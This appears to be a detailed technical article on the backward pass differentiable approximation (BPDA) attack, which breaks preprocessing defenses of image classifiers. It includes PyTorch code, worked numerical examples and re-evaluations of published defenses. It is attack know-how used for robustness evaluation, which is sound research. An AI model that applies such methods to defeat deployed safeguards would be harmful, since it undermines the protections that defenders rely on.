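The left side is the gradient that the attacker wants and can't compute, and ordinary backpropagation provides the right side. (An attack differentiates the loss L(f(·), y) rather than f itself, but the substitution is the same.)

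A function can stay close to x without having a derivative close to 1, as rounding shows, so using 1 as the defense's derivative is a guess. Athalye and colleagues concede that the approximation is imperfect, but they found that many steps together still produce an adversarial example.

Built into projected gradient descent, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Call the current image x.
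2. Run the real preprocessor to get z = g(x), then run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss as far as z, and stop there.
4. Use that gradient as if it belonged to x: x ← Π[ x + α · sign( ∇L(f(z), y) ) ], with the gradient taken at z.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, count a success only if the real defended model mislabels x.

The attacker updates x, not z. The budget also applies to x, because x is the image the attacker submits. Any change g then makes to x does not count toward the budget.

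Each step follows only an approximate gradient, so the attack often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking any iterative attack by doubling the number of steps. If more attacks then succeed, the original number was too small.

### The substitution in code

Machine-learning libraries compute gradients automatically, so the attacker has to make the library skip g on the way back. In PyTorch this usually takes one line:

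`z = x + (g(x) - x).detach()`

The `detach` function returns the same numbers but marks them as constants. In the forward pass, z = x + (g(x) − x), which equals g(x) apart from a possible error in the last digit. In the backward pass, g(x) − x is a constant, so the derivative of z with respect to x is 1. For x = 0.40 and g(x) = 0.50, the classifier receives 0.50, but the library differentiates x + 0.10. In JAX, another such library, the corresponding function is `stop_gradient`, and the official documentation shows how to build a straight-through estimator with it.

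One can also write the backward rule out by hand. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, print a JPEG layer with two methods. The forward method compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward method returns the incoming gradient unchanged. (The listing is best read as pseudocode. PyTorch calls a custom backward method only on its special autograd functions, and an ordinary layer like the one in the book would ignore it.)

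*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a toolbox that implements this substitution. The call `BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)` returns a layer that runs the real defense in the forward pass and uses the derivative of `forwardsub`, here the identity, in the backward pass. A user can also supply the backward rule directly. Any gradient attack can then run unchanged on the wrapped model.

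The advertorch tutorial *Attack, Defense, and BPDA* chains JPEG compression, rounding to five bits and a median filter in front of a small digit classifier, and uses a single identity as the backward pass for all three. It runs PGD for 1,000 steps of 0.005 against the defended classifier and 40 steps of 0.01 against the undefended one, both with ε = 0.15. The tutorial attacks only five digit images, so it demonstrates the code but doesn't measure how well the attack works.

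### A worked example

Suppose the picture has two pixels, x = (0.40, 0.60). Let g round each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and let the loss be L(z) = z₁² + 2z₂, with gradient (2z₁, 2). The step size is 0.1, and the budget is 0.3, which is unrealistically large but keeps the example short.

| Steps taken | x | g(x) | Loss | Gradient at g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.25 | (1.0, 2) |
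| 1 | (0.50, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.75) | 1.75 | (1.0, 2) |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.75) | 1.75 | (1.0, 2) |
| 3 | (0.70, 0.90) | (0.75, 1.00) | 2.5625 | (1.5, 2) |

Both entries of the gradient stay positive, so every step raises both pixels by 0.1. The true gradient of the defended model is (0, 0) at all four points, so ordinary PGD would have stayed at a loss of 1.25.

The second step leaves g(x) and the loss unchanged, but it moves the first pixel of x to 0.60, just short of the threshold at 0.625, and the third step moves it across. Like a latent weight, x accumulates updates even while g(x) stays the same. If the attacker instead applied each update to the processed image, the attack would never progress, because (0.50, 0.50) would become (0.60, 0.60) and round back to (0.50, 0.50) every time.

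The backward pass matches the forward pass poorly. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.3 at every step, while the actual rises are 0.5, 0 and 0.8125. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, which were right.

### Surrogates other than the identity

The identity is possible only if g returns something of the same shape as its input. Thermometer encoding on ten levels turns one brightness value into ten numbers, so here the attacker needs some other function. Athalye and colleagues named the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the exact function forwards and uses the derivative of any differentiable surrogate s ≈ g backwards:

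gradient for x ≈ Jₛ(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

Here Jₛ(x) is the matrix of derivatives of s at x. When s is the identity, Jₛ(x) is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For a general s, the line of code becomes `z = s(x) + (g(x) - s(x)).detach()`.

The network may also have one or more non-differentiable steps inside it. For that case, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, describe choosing a surrogate for each step and using all of them in the backward pass. This gives a coarse gradient, like the ones that straight-through estimators produce in training. They point out that it is not the gradient of either the real network or the network with the surrogates in place.

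The definition of BPDA doesn't specify the surrogate, so the name covers more than one attack. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposes a preprocessor that perturbs the input with its own adversarial attack, which uses a sign function. One BPDA attack on this preprocessor replaces the sign function with a smooth function, either x/(1 + |x|) or tanh x, and backpropagates through the preprocessor's update rule. Another, called BPDA-I, replaces the whole preprocessor with the identity.

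The choice can matter a great deal. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, re-implemented BaRT, a defense that applies a random sequence of image transformations. Its designers had attacked it with what they called BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and backpropagating through the imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this attack with others on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with ε = 16/255 and 40 steps. Without an attack, accuracy was about 88%. Under attack it was:

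| Gradient used for the transformations | Full defense | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Learned imitations (a few identities) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where it exists, learned imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1% |

The identity, which requires no training, beat the learned imitations by 16 and 24 points. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several explanations. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network can't imitate a crop that shifts content across a 224-pixel-wide image. The imitation networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they are applied to images that other transformations have altered. And since the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of several transformations, one bad imitation can make the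 whole product inaccurate.

The exact gradient beat both wherever it existed, so replacing a derivative that already works is a poor idea by default. Mucsányi and colleagues still ranked BaRT among the best defenses in 2023, based on its designers' evaluation. Sitawarin and colleagues' results make that ranking hard to maintain, although they had to work without the original code.

### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

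A transfer attack targets f alone, in the hope that the resulting image also fools f(g(x)). It takes the gradient at x, whereas the identity backward pass takes it at g(x). Suppose g again rounds to multiples of 0.25, the image is a single pixel at 0.40, the loss is (z − 0.45)², and the budget is 0.25. At 0.40 the gradient is −0.1, so the transfer attack darkens the pixel to 0.15, where the undefended loss is 0.09. The defense then rounds 0.15 to 0.25, which reduces the loss to 0.04. At g(0.40) = 0.50 the gradient is +0.1, so the identity backward pass brightens the pixel to 0.65. The defense rounds this to 0.75, where the loss is 0.09.

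Using the surrogate in both passes is a related mistake. This is the transfer attack if the surrogate is the identity. With any other surrogate, the attacker targets f(s(x)), which is not the deployed model. When Athalye and colleagues tried using the surrogate in both passes, it was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model, and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, repeats the advice to keep the original transformation in the forward pass, because only that transformation gives the true loss.

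Finite differences avoid derivatives altogether. The attacker nudges the input by ±η in some direction v, runs the real model on both versions, and computes

( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

For a step function, the estimated slope depends heavily on η. In the worked example, the second pixel is at 0.60 and the rounding threshold is at 0.625. With η = 0.01, neither nudge crosses the threshold and the slope is 0. With η = 0.05 it is 5, and with η = 0.1 it is 2.5. The identity backward pass gives 2 whatever the distance to the threshold. It also needs only one forward and one backward pass per gradient, while nudging every value of a CIFAR-10 image separately takes 6,144 runs of the model. Other gradient-free attacks are more efficient, but Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need over 100,000 queries.

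*DRIFT* (2025) uses finite differences to check identity-backward gradients on a defense that filters the image. It compares slopes along ten random directions per image, finds mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01, and takes these as evidence that the gradients are informative. The mismatches may be too large to support that conclusion. The median gradient has length 1.67, so for an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, a typical slope along a random direction is about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the reported mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes themselves, and a gradient of zero might have passed too. For pure rounding, agreement would not even be desirable, because with a small η the finite difference is almost always 0, and the attacker uses the identity backward pass to avoid a zero gradient.

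Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness and leaves the zero gradients of rounding at zero. Against a defense that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker therefore combines it with BPDA:

gradient for x ≈ average over k of ∇L(f(zₖ), y), taken at zₖ = gₖ(x)

where gₖ is the preprocessor with its k-th random draw. Recent evaluations keep the two ingredients apart. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), which concerns AI systems that control physical equipment, wraps all its gradient attacks in an identity backward pass and adds EOT variants for models with random inference. *PurSAMERE* (2026) first fixes the random seed of an image purifier, so that the defense becomes deterministic, and attacks it with the identity alone. It then adds EOT. One configuration uses 200 steps with 20 draws each, which means 4,000 purifications per image.

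### When nothing has been replaced

Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also give a more useful gradient on a network that is already differentiable. Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and remove it over many network evaluations, are a common case. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that their exact gradients exist but take too much time and memory to compute, so attackers treat the purifier as the identity in the backward pass. An attack can therefore count as BPDA even if the model contains no rounding, as long as the attacker has replaced some part of the backward pass.

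*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is hard to reconcile with this requirement. It proposes an addition to adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples) that changes only how the network learns its weights. At test time, the model is an ordinary image classifier with no preprocessor. Yet the paper reports the model's accuracy under a "BPDA" attack with 20 iterations, and describes the attack as approximating the gradient of the "defense function" with a differentiable surrogate. It doesn't identify the function or the surrogate.

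If they replaced nothing, the attack was ordinary PGD and should have given similar results. It did not. On CIFAR-10, the baseline network without their addition has these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.41% |
| "BPDA", 20 iterations | 75.62% |
| PGD, transferred from an identically trained network | 62.63% |
| PGD, direct | 52.77% |
| AutoAttack | 47.1% |

The "BPDA" attack is by far the weakest, weaker even than the transferred examples. Perhaps Jin and colleagues replaced some layer with a bad surrogate, or ran the attack with a smaller budget or step size. Either way, their method's improvement under this attack, from 75.62% to 78.87%, is no evidence of robustness beyond the improvement from 52.77% to 55.11% under direct PGD.

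Dhillon and Carlini had warned that BPDA applies an incorrect gradient, and that unless the attacker is very careful, attacks often do worse with it than without it. They advised against treating it as a "magic black-box". An evaluator who is unsure can run the attack with and without BPDA, and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA and tested it in a study of the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions each defense's designers had set.

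| Defense | Data | Main attack technique | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA, with EOT for random ones | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Attack on the undefended classifier | 5% |
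| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradient attack | 15% |

The figures are for each defense alone, without added adversarial training, except in the last two rows. They can't be used to rank the defenses because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. The attack only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The defenses in the last two rows did not obscure their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

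Four of the seven attacks needed BPDA. Among the input transformations, an identity backward pass was enough for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic that detects adversarial examples from the distances between an input and its neighbors, and it was not meant as a defense. The attack on it needed no gradient through the detector. Athalye and colleagues made images that the undefended classifier mislabeled with high confidence, and the detector classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

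The study covered every eligible paper from one conference, so it did not select easy targets. Its reliance on re-implementations is a weakness. According to Carlini and colleagues, these took five times as long as the attacks, and one was wrong.

The mistake concerned stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons. In a layer of m neurons, the defense draws r times, with replacement, and keeps every neuron that comes up at least once. The chance of neuron j per draw is pⱼ, its share of the layer's total activation, so it stays on with probability

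qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

The original defense used r = m and averaged the outputs of many runs. Carlini's re-implementation left out the averaging, which lowered accuracy on clean images, so he set r = 2m to restore it. In a layer of 100 equally active neurons, this change raises the share that stays on from 63% to 87%, so the attacked version was much less random than the original defense.

Dhillon, who led the design of the defense, published the correction with Carlini in 2020. Against the proper implementation, the EOT attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 iterations. Examples transferred from the undefended network produced that label 70% of the time, a sign of masked gradients. Dhillon and Carlini then kept the random switching in the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031.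 The original verdict on the defense was therefore right, but five of the seven defenses needed BPDA, rather than the four first reported.

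## Why the substitution works when the output stays close to the input

Athalye and colleagues justified the derivative of 1 on the grounds that g(x) is close to x. Since a rounding function has slope 0 at almost every point, this argument makes sense only for the average slope over a distance. An attacker needs to know how much g's output changes when a pixel moves by several brightness steps, and over that distance the average slope of a rounding function can be close to 1.

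### The argument step by step

Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation d to the image. The classifier's input then changes from g(x) to g(x + d). Write w for the gradient of the loss at g(x), which ordinary backpropagation provides. If the loss is roughly linear in that region,

change in loss ≈ w · ( g(x + d) − g(x) ) = w · d + w · r

where r = g(x + d) − g(x) − d is whatever g adds to the perturbation or takes away from it. The identity backward pass accounts for w · d and ignores w · r. PGD picks the sign of each entry of d to make w · d as large as the budget allows, so the loss rises unless w · r cancels that gain.

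The case for ignoring w · r rests on three premises:

1. g(x) is close to x.
2. The classifier's gradient changes little between x and g(x), and from there to g(x + d). Otherwise the linear approximation fails.
3. The perturbation survives g on average, so that r has no systematic tendency to cancel d.

The premise about the classifier's gradient is plausible for many networks. Athalye and colleagues cite Goodfellow and others, who attribute adversarial examples to the largely linear behavior of networks. The premise is still an assumption about each particular network. The theorem by Yin and colleagues doesn't prove it, because that theorem concerns the weights of a small network and an average over Gaussian inputs.

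### A worst-case bound

Rounding to levels that lie Δ apart moves a pixel by at most Δ/2. In the worst case it moves x by Δ/2 in one direction and x + d by Δ/2 in the other, so for each pixel

| g(x + d) − g(x) − d | ≤ Δ

Dividing by d shows that the average slope of g between x and x + d lies between 1 − Δ/d and 1 + Δ/d. With Δ = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the slope is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the identity is a good approximation. With d = 0.001, the bounds are −9 and 11, and the actual slope is either 0 or 10. The identity therefore approximates the slope of a rounding function well over distances much longer than Δ, but not over shorter ones.

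The same reasoning covers any preprocessor that never moves a pixel by more than some amount δ. Each entry of r is then at most 2δ in size. If the attacker uses the full budget ε on every pixel, w · d equals ε · Σ|wᵢ|, and w · r can cancel at most 2δ · Σ|wᵢ| of it. To first order, the loss rises by at least

(ε − 2δ) · Σ|wᵢ|

This guarantees some gain whenever δ is less than half of ε. Ordinary 8-bit rounding has δ = 0.5/255, so with ε = 8/255 the attack keeps at least seven eighths of the predicted rise. With 5 bits, Δ is 8.2/255, slightly more than ε, so the guarantee no longer holds. With the 3 bits that Guo and colleagues used, Δ is 36.4/255, more than four times ε, yet an identity backward pass still defeated that defense.

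### Averaging over many pixels

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that rounding works against the attacker at every pixel simultaneously. Consider instead a pixel whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its rounding cell, the range of width Δ in which all values round to the same level. The attacker brightens it by d, which is smaller than Δ. The pixel crosses into the next cell if it started within d of the upper edge, which has probability d/Δ. If it crosses, the output jumps by Δ, and otherwise the output doesn't change. The mean change is

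(d/Δ) · Δ + (1 − d/Δ) · 0 = d

If d is larger than Δ, rounding preserves the whole multiples of Δ exactly, and the remainder follows the same rule. So the mean change is always d, and the average slope is exactly 1. The calculation is the same as for random noise added before rounding, except that the variation in pixel values across the picture replaces the noise.

For 3-bit color and ε = 8/255, about 22% of the pixels (8/36.4) jump by 36.4/255 and the other 78% don't change. The mean shift is 8/255, as the attacker intended. The identity is a poor estimate for any single pixel, because the standard deviation of its shift is 15.1/255, almost twice the mean.

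A 224 × 224 image with three color channels has 150,528 values. Suppose the gradient has the same magnitude at all of them and they cross their rounding thresholds independently. The intended shifts all raise the loss, so their effects add up to 150,528 × 8 units. The random deviations partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of √150,528 × 15.1, or about 388 × 15.1 units, which is about 0.5% of the intended total. To first order, the loss therefore rises almost exactly as much as it would without the rounding.

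This calculation only illustrates why the errors can cancel, because real pictures and networks violate each of its assumptions:

- The gradient is not equally large everywhere. If 1,000 values carried all of it in equal shares, the total effect would vary by about 6%, and if ten did, by about 60%.
- Neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a patch of sky may cross a threshold all at once. If the values moved in blocks of 100, the variation would be about 5%.
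- Pixel values are not always spread evenly over their cells. In a scanned digit most pixels are pure black or pure white. A black pixel raised to 8/255 is still below the first threshold at 18.2/255 and rounds back to 0, so here rounding really does remove the perturbation.
- The jumps of 36.4/255 are much larger than the budget, and the loss may not be linear over that distance.

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report measurements that fit the averaging argument. They attacked six older preprocessors on 100 ImageNet pictures, using an identity backward pass and allowing a root-mean-square perturbation of up to 0.05. They also measured how far each preprocessor moves a picture. Bit-depth reduction moved pictures by 0.071. If the two figures are on the same scale, this exceeds the entire perturbation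 budget, so the worst-case bound gives no guarantee. The attack still produced its chosen wrong label on more than 90% of the pictures within 50 steps. Feature Distillation, a variant of JPEG compression tuned to remove adversarial perturbations, moved pictures by 0.134, and the attack's success rate stayed below 20%.

### Three thought experiments

The phrase "g(x) is close to x" is vague about how close and what has to be close. Three hypothetical preprocessors help make it precise.

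Let the first add a tiny, fast ripple to every pixel:

g(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

Suppose a defense changes each brightness value x to g(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x). The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, and g is smooth, so backpropagation can compute its derivative. That derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign for 47% of brightness values. An attacker who follows the true gradient will go back and forth almost at random. Treating g as the identity in the backward pass works much better, because over a distance of 8/255 the sine ripple can change the output by at most 0.002, about 6% of the distance, so the average slope is between 0.94 and 1.06. Athalye and colleagues count such cases as shattered gradients too, because a differentiable operation can have gradients that don't lead to a higher loss.

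Next, let g flip the picture left to right. A person sees the same scene, and a good classifier gives the same label, but the original and flipped pictures generally have unrelated pixels at the same position. Suppose a row has three pixels and the gradient at the flipped row is (1, 1, −1). With an identity backward pass, the attacker adds (ε, ε, −ε) to the original row and expects the loss to rise by 3ε. The flip turns this perturbation into (−ε, ε, ε), so the loss falls by ε. In a large picture, about half the signs will match by chance, so the total effect will be near zero. The flip has an exact derivative, so the attacker can correct this just by flipping the gradient back.

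Finally, imagine a perfect denoiser that returns the clean picture for every input within ε of it. Its output is always within ε of its input, so by the standards of this field it stays very close. But g(x + d) − g(x) is 0 for every allowed perturbation, so r is −d and cancels the perturbation entirely. The identity backward pass will report healthy, nonzero gradients at each step and never get anywhere. Here the failure is correct, because the defended model has no adversarial examples to find, apart from pictures it already gets wrong. (No real denoiser can do this for every picture. Two different pictures less than 2ε apart share some nearby inputs, and g cannot return both.)

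Closeness helps if g changes the input only by amounts that are small compared with ε, not merely within ε. Otherwise, the average slope of g over a distance of about ε has to be near 1. For a whole picture, this means that each output pixel changes by roughly as much as the same input pixel does. The ripple meets both conditions, three-bit rounding meets only the slope condition, and the flip and the denoiser meet neither.

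### Defenses built to be far from the identity

Some researchers saw the premise g(x) ≈ x as the attack's weak point and designed preprocessors that violate it. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Chang Xiao and Changxi Zheng) proposes running an adversarial attack on the input before classifying it. The preprocessor starts from a random point near the input and takes 13 steps toward fooling a small external network. It can change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the attacker's limit of 0.031. A classifier trained on pictures distorted in this way then assigns the label.

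They varied the external network to see how the distance between g(x) and x affects the identity attack. Because g is random, they measured the distance from x to the average of 5,000 outputs, at the pixel where it was largest. On CIFAR-10, with accuracy without an attack between 81.6% and 83.0% throughout, they found:

| Training of the external network | Distance of average output from x | Accuracy under identity attack |
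|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 30.6% |
| 1 epoch | 0.033 | 30.7% |
| 2 epochs | 0.036 | 40.0% |
| 5 epochs | 0.067 | 46.4% |
| 10 epochs | 0.130 | 62.3% |
| 20 epochs | 0.136 | 62.9% |
| Adversarial training | 0.272 | 80.5% |

(The last distance exceeds the limit of 0.2 in the defense's own definition, so the distances may be on a different scale.)

The top row supports the condition on the average slope. With an untrained external network, any single output can be far from x, but the random changes nearly cancel when averaged. If the average output stays near x for every x, then moving x by d must also move the average output by about d. An attacker who averages over many draws, as Xiao and Zheng did, can then use the identity as the backward pass.

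We can't tell from the table how much of the rise to 80.5% comes from bad gradients. Some of it may be a real gain in robustness, because each row has its own classifier, trained on its own kind of distortion, and Xiao and Zheng say that strong distortions in training force a classifier to become more robust.

A better surrogate, which replaces the sign function inside the preprocessor with a smooth curve, worked when the preprocessor took only one or two steps but failed when it took more than about five, because approximation errors build up from step to step. Another, a neural network trained to imitate the whole preprocessor, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The lowest reported accuracy for the final defense is 78.1%, compared with 82.9% without an attack.

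The 78.1% figure comes from a black-box transfer attack. The strongest BPDA attack left accuracy at 80.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the transfer attack left 40.2% and BPDA left 47.9%. A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is one of the standard signs of masked gradients, so true robustness is probably below 78.1%. We can't tell how far below from the transfer attack, because it can greatly overestimate robustness. It left a network with ordinary adversarial training at 77.5%, while PGD cut the same network to 42.7%.

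Nobody appears to have published a later attack on this defense. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, in which Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine defenses that optimize the input or the network at test time. They warn that an identity backward pass can be weaker against procedures with many iterations, which agrees with what Xiao and Zheng observed. But all nine defenses were less robust than their designers had reported. One of them, which optimizes each picture before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 79.2% under attack. An attack that uses only the predicted labels, and no gradients, reduced this to 66.6%, the same accuracy the classifier achieves without the preprocessor.

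Qiu and colleagues say that a preprocessor's output should differ strongly from its input. The preprocessor should also preserve the classifier's predictions, behave randomly, and have no derivative. Their main design applies Feature Distillation and then stretches and squeezes the picture along a random grid. In another version of the work, *An Effective and Efficient Preprocessing-based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues report that the distortion drops 20% to 30% of the pixels and moves more than 90% of them to new coordinates.

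The identity backward pass does badly here, as it would against a mirror flip. With one wrong label chosen at random as the target for each picture, the attack produced that label on 2% of the pictures, and on 7% when combined with EOT over 30 random draws. The combined attack did lower the defended classifier's accuracy from 95% to 58%, and an attack that accepted any wrong label would probably have lowered it further.

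Qiu and colleagues also report that three standard attacks never succeeded. But they seem to have computed the adversarial examples on the undefended network and then passed them through the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) rejects the same kind of evidence for another preprocessor, because neutralizing examples made for the base classifier does not show that a defense is robust.

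### Matching the surrogate to the transformation

If g is far from the identity, an attacker would naturally choose a surrogate that resembles g. Qiu and colleagues themselves took a step in this direction by leaving out the compression when computing gradients and using EOT on the random distortion. They then tested the resulting images against the complete defense. The attack produced the chosen label on half of the images after 59 rounds, 70% after 207 and 90% after 7,424, when accuracy was about 8%.

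Qiu and colleagues called the attack impractical because 10,000 iterations took almost 20 hours for 100 pictures, or about 12 minutes each, on a server with four consumer graphics cards. Athalye and colleagues had also run up to 10,000 iterations, and they argued that a limit on the attacker's computing power is not a meaningful form of security. Qiu and colleagues also showed that repeating the compression three times kept the success rate below 50% for all 10,000 iterations. But an attack that leaves the compression out of its calculations will get worse as the compression gets stronger. A better attack would run the compression in the forward pass, treat only that part as the identity in the backward pass, and differentiate the distortion exactly.

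The distortion has an exact derivative. Once the random grid is fixed, each output pixel is a copy or a weighted average of particular input pixels. A white-box attacker runs the preprocessor on their own computer, so they know which grid they drew. Qiu and colleagues argue that randomness makes g hard to approximate, and as evidence they trained a neural network to imitate it. The network's average error was 0.16, more than three times the attack budget, and it led to no successful attacks. But a single fixed network can't reproduce a distortion that changes on every run, and the attacker doesn't need such a network because they can compute the exact derivative for each grid they draw.

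In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that white-box defenses should avoid randomness where possible. They give evidence that removing it makes defenses easier to evaluate without weakening those that are truly robust.

Results on other distortions suggest that exact derivatives matter more than distance. By Qiu and colleagues' measure, random resizing and padding changes pictures about as much as the grid distortion does. In their tests, the identity attack almost never succeeded against it, but the defense failed completely within 50 rounds once they averaged gradients over random draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked a preprocessor that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, which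 makes it very different from the original pixel by pixel. Fifty steps of ordinary PGD, with a single random angle per step, made the classifier fail on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 8/255.

Sitawarin and colleagues showed that exact derivatives also beat the identity on BaRT, the defense that applies a random sequence of transformations. They then built a version with only differentiable transformations and tuned it for robustness. Its accuracy on ten ImageNet classes was 70.8% under a standard EOT attack and 6.3% under their own attack, which used a better loss function and optimizer. *DRIFT* later reported accuracy close to zero for BaRT itself under adaptive attacks at ε = 4/255, a quarter of the budget Sitawarin and colleagues had used.

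Where no exact derivative exists, an attacker can train a surrogate, but a surrogate that closely matches g's values may still have a poor slope, as the ripple shows. The learned imitations of BaRT's transformations, for example, were trained only to reproduce output values. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared three surrogates in a program that searches for good attacks automatically. Against thermometer encoding, whose output looks nothing like its input, attacks using the identity left the model with 18.5% accuracy, while those using a small nonlinear network left it with 3.7%. Against JPEG compression, the identity was the best of the three, which Yao and colleagues attributed to overfitting in the trained networks. In one of the JPEG models, however, the difference was only 84.0% against 86.2%, and a second layer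 of defense was also masking the gradient.

### What the classifier has to tolerate

A preprocessor that changes the picture drastically also creates a problem for the defender, because the classifier still has to recognize the output. Gao and colleagues point out that preprocessing doesn't protect a classifier that gives the same answer with or without it. If f(g(x)) = f(x) for all inputs, including perturbed ones, the attacker can ignore g and attack f alone. For example, if a classifier treats mirror images alike, a perturbation computed for the original picture works just as well after a mirror flip.

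They prove a version of this trade-off in a deliberately simple model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at its sign. The defense adds random noise with mean 1, which also shifts both classes upward by 1, so that the lower one is now centered on the classifier's threshold. The defender can then retrain the classifier to correct for the shift, and can take a majority vote over many random draws. With noise of standard deviation 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give these values:

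| Model | Correct without attack | Correct despite attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise added, retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. By that measure, the noise helps, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier learns to handle the noise, and it disappears when the vote exactly restores the undefended model. The defense in this example never gives a higher absolute share of correct answers under attack than no defense.

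The theorem covers only this toy model, but Gao and colleagues saw the same tendency in real image classifiers, whose robustness dropped after fine-tuning on preprocessed pictures. The defense by Qiu and colleagues uses an existing classifier without retraining it and has 95% accuracy on clean pictures. To protect that classifier, the distortion must leave ordinary pictures recognizable to it and remove the effect of the attacker's perturbation on attacked ones.

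## Rounding pixel values and rounding inside the network

A defender can round pixel values before the network receives them, or round the network's weights and activations. Attackers sometimes have to round too, because ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers.

### Bit-depth reduction and feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce a pixel x between 0 and 1 to b bits with the formula

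g(x) = round( (2ᵇ − 1) · x ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With b bits, the quantization step is Δ = 1/(2ᵇ − 1). This is 17/255 for 4 bits, and with 1 bit every pixel becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. Xu and colleagues argued that images carry far more color detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess.

They first tested the rounding alone, against nine to eleven attacks (depending on the dataset) that took no account of it:

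| Data and bit depth | Clean accuracy, without and with rounding | Accuracy under attack, without and with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 94.8%, 93.1% | 2.3%, 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 69.7%, 68.0% | 2.8%, 52.1% |

These averages combine very different results for different attacks. On ImageNet, accuracy was 84% against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. It was 5% against a single gradient-sign step of 2/255 and 4% against an iterated version limited to 1/255. Both sign attacks change nearly every pixel, so the average shift remains after rounding. The Carlini–Wagner images are much closer to the originals, and perhaps they have too little margin to withstand the noise that rounding adds.

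MNIST is a special case because most pixels in its scanned digits are close to 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can't move pixels that start below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the cutoff at 0.5, and can flip only the gray pixels along the edges of the strokes. Some of the protection from 1-bit rounding is therefore probably real for this dataset and budget.

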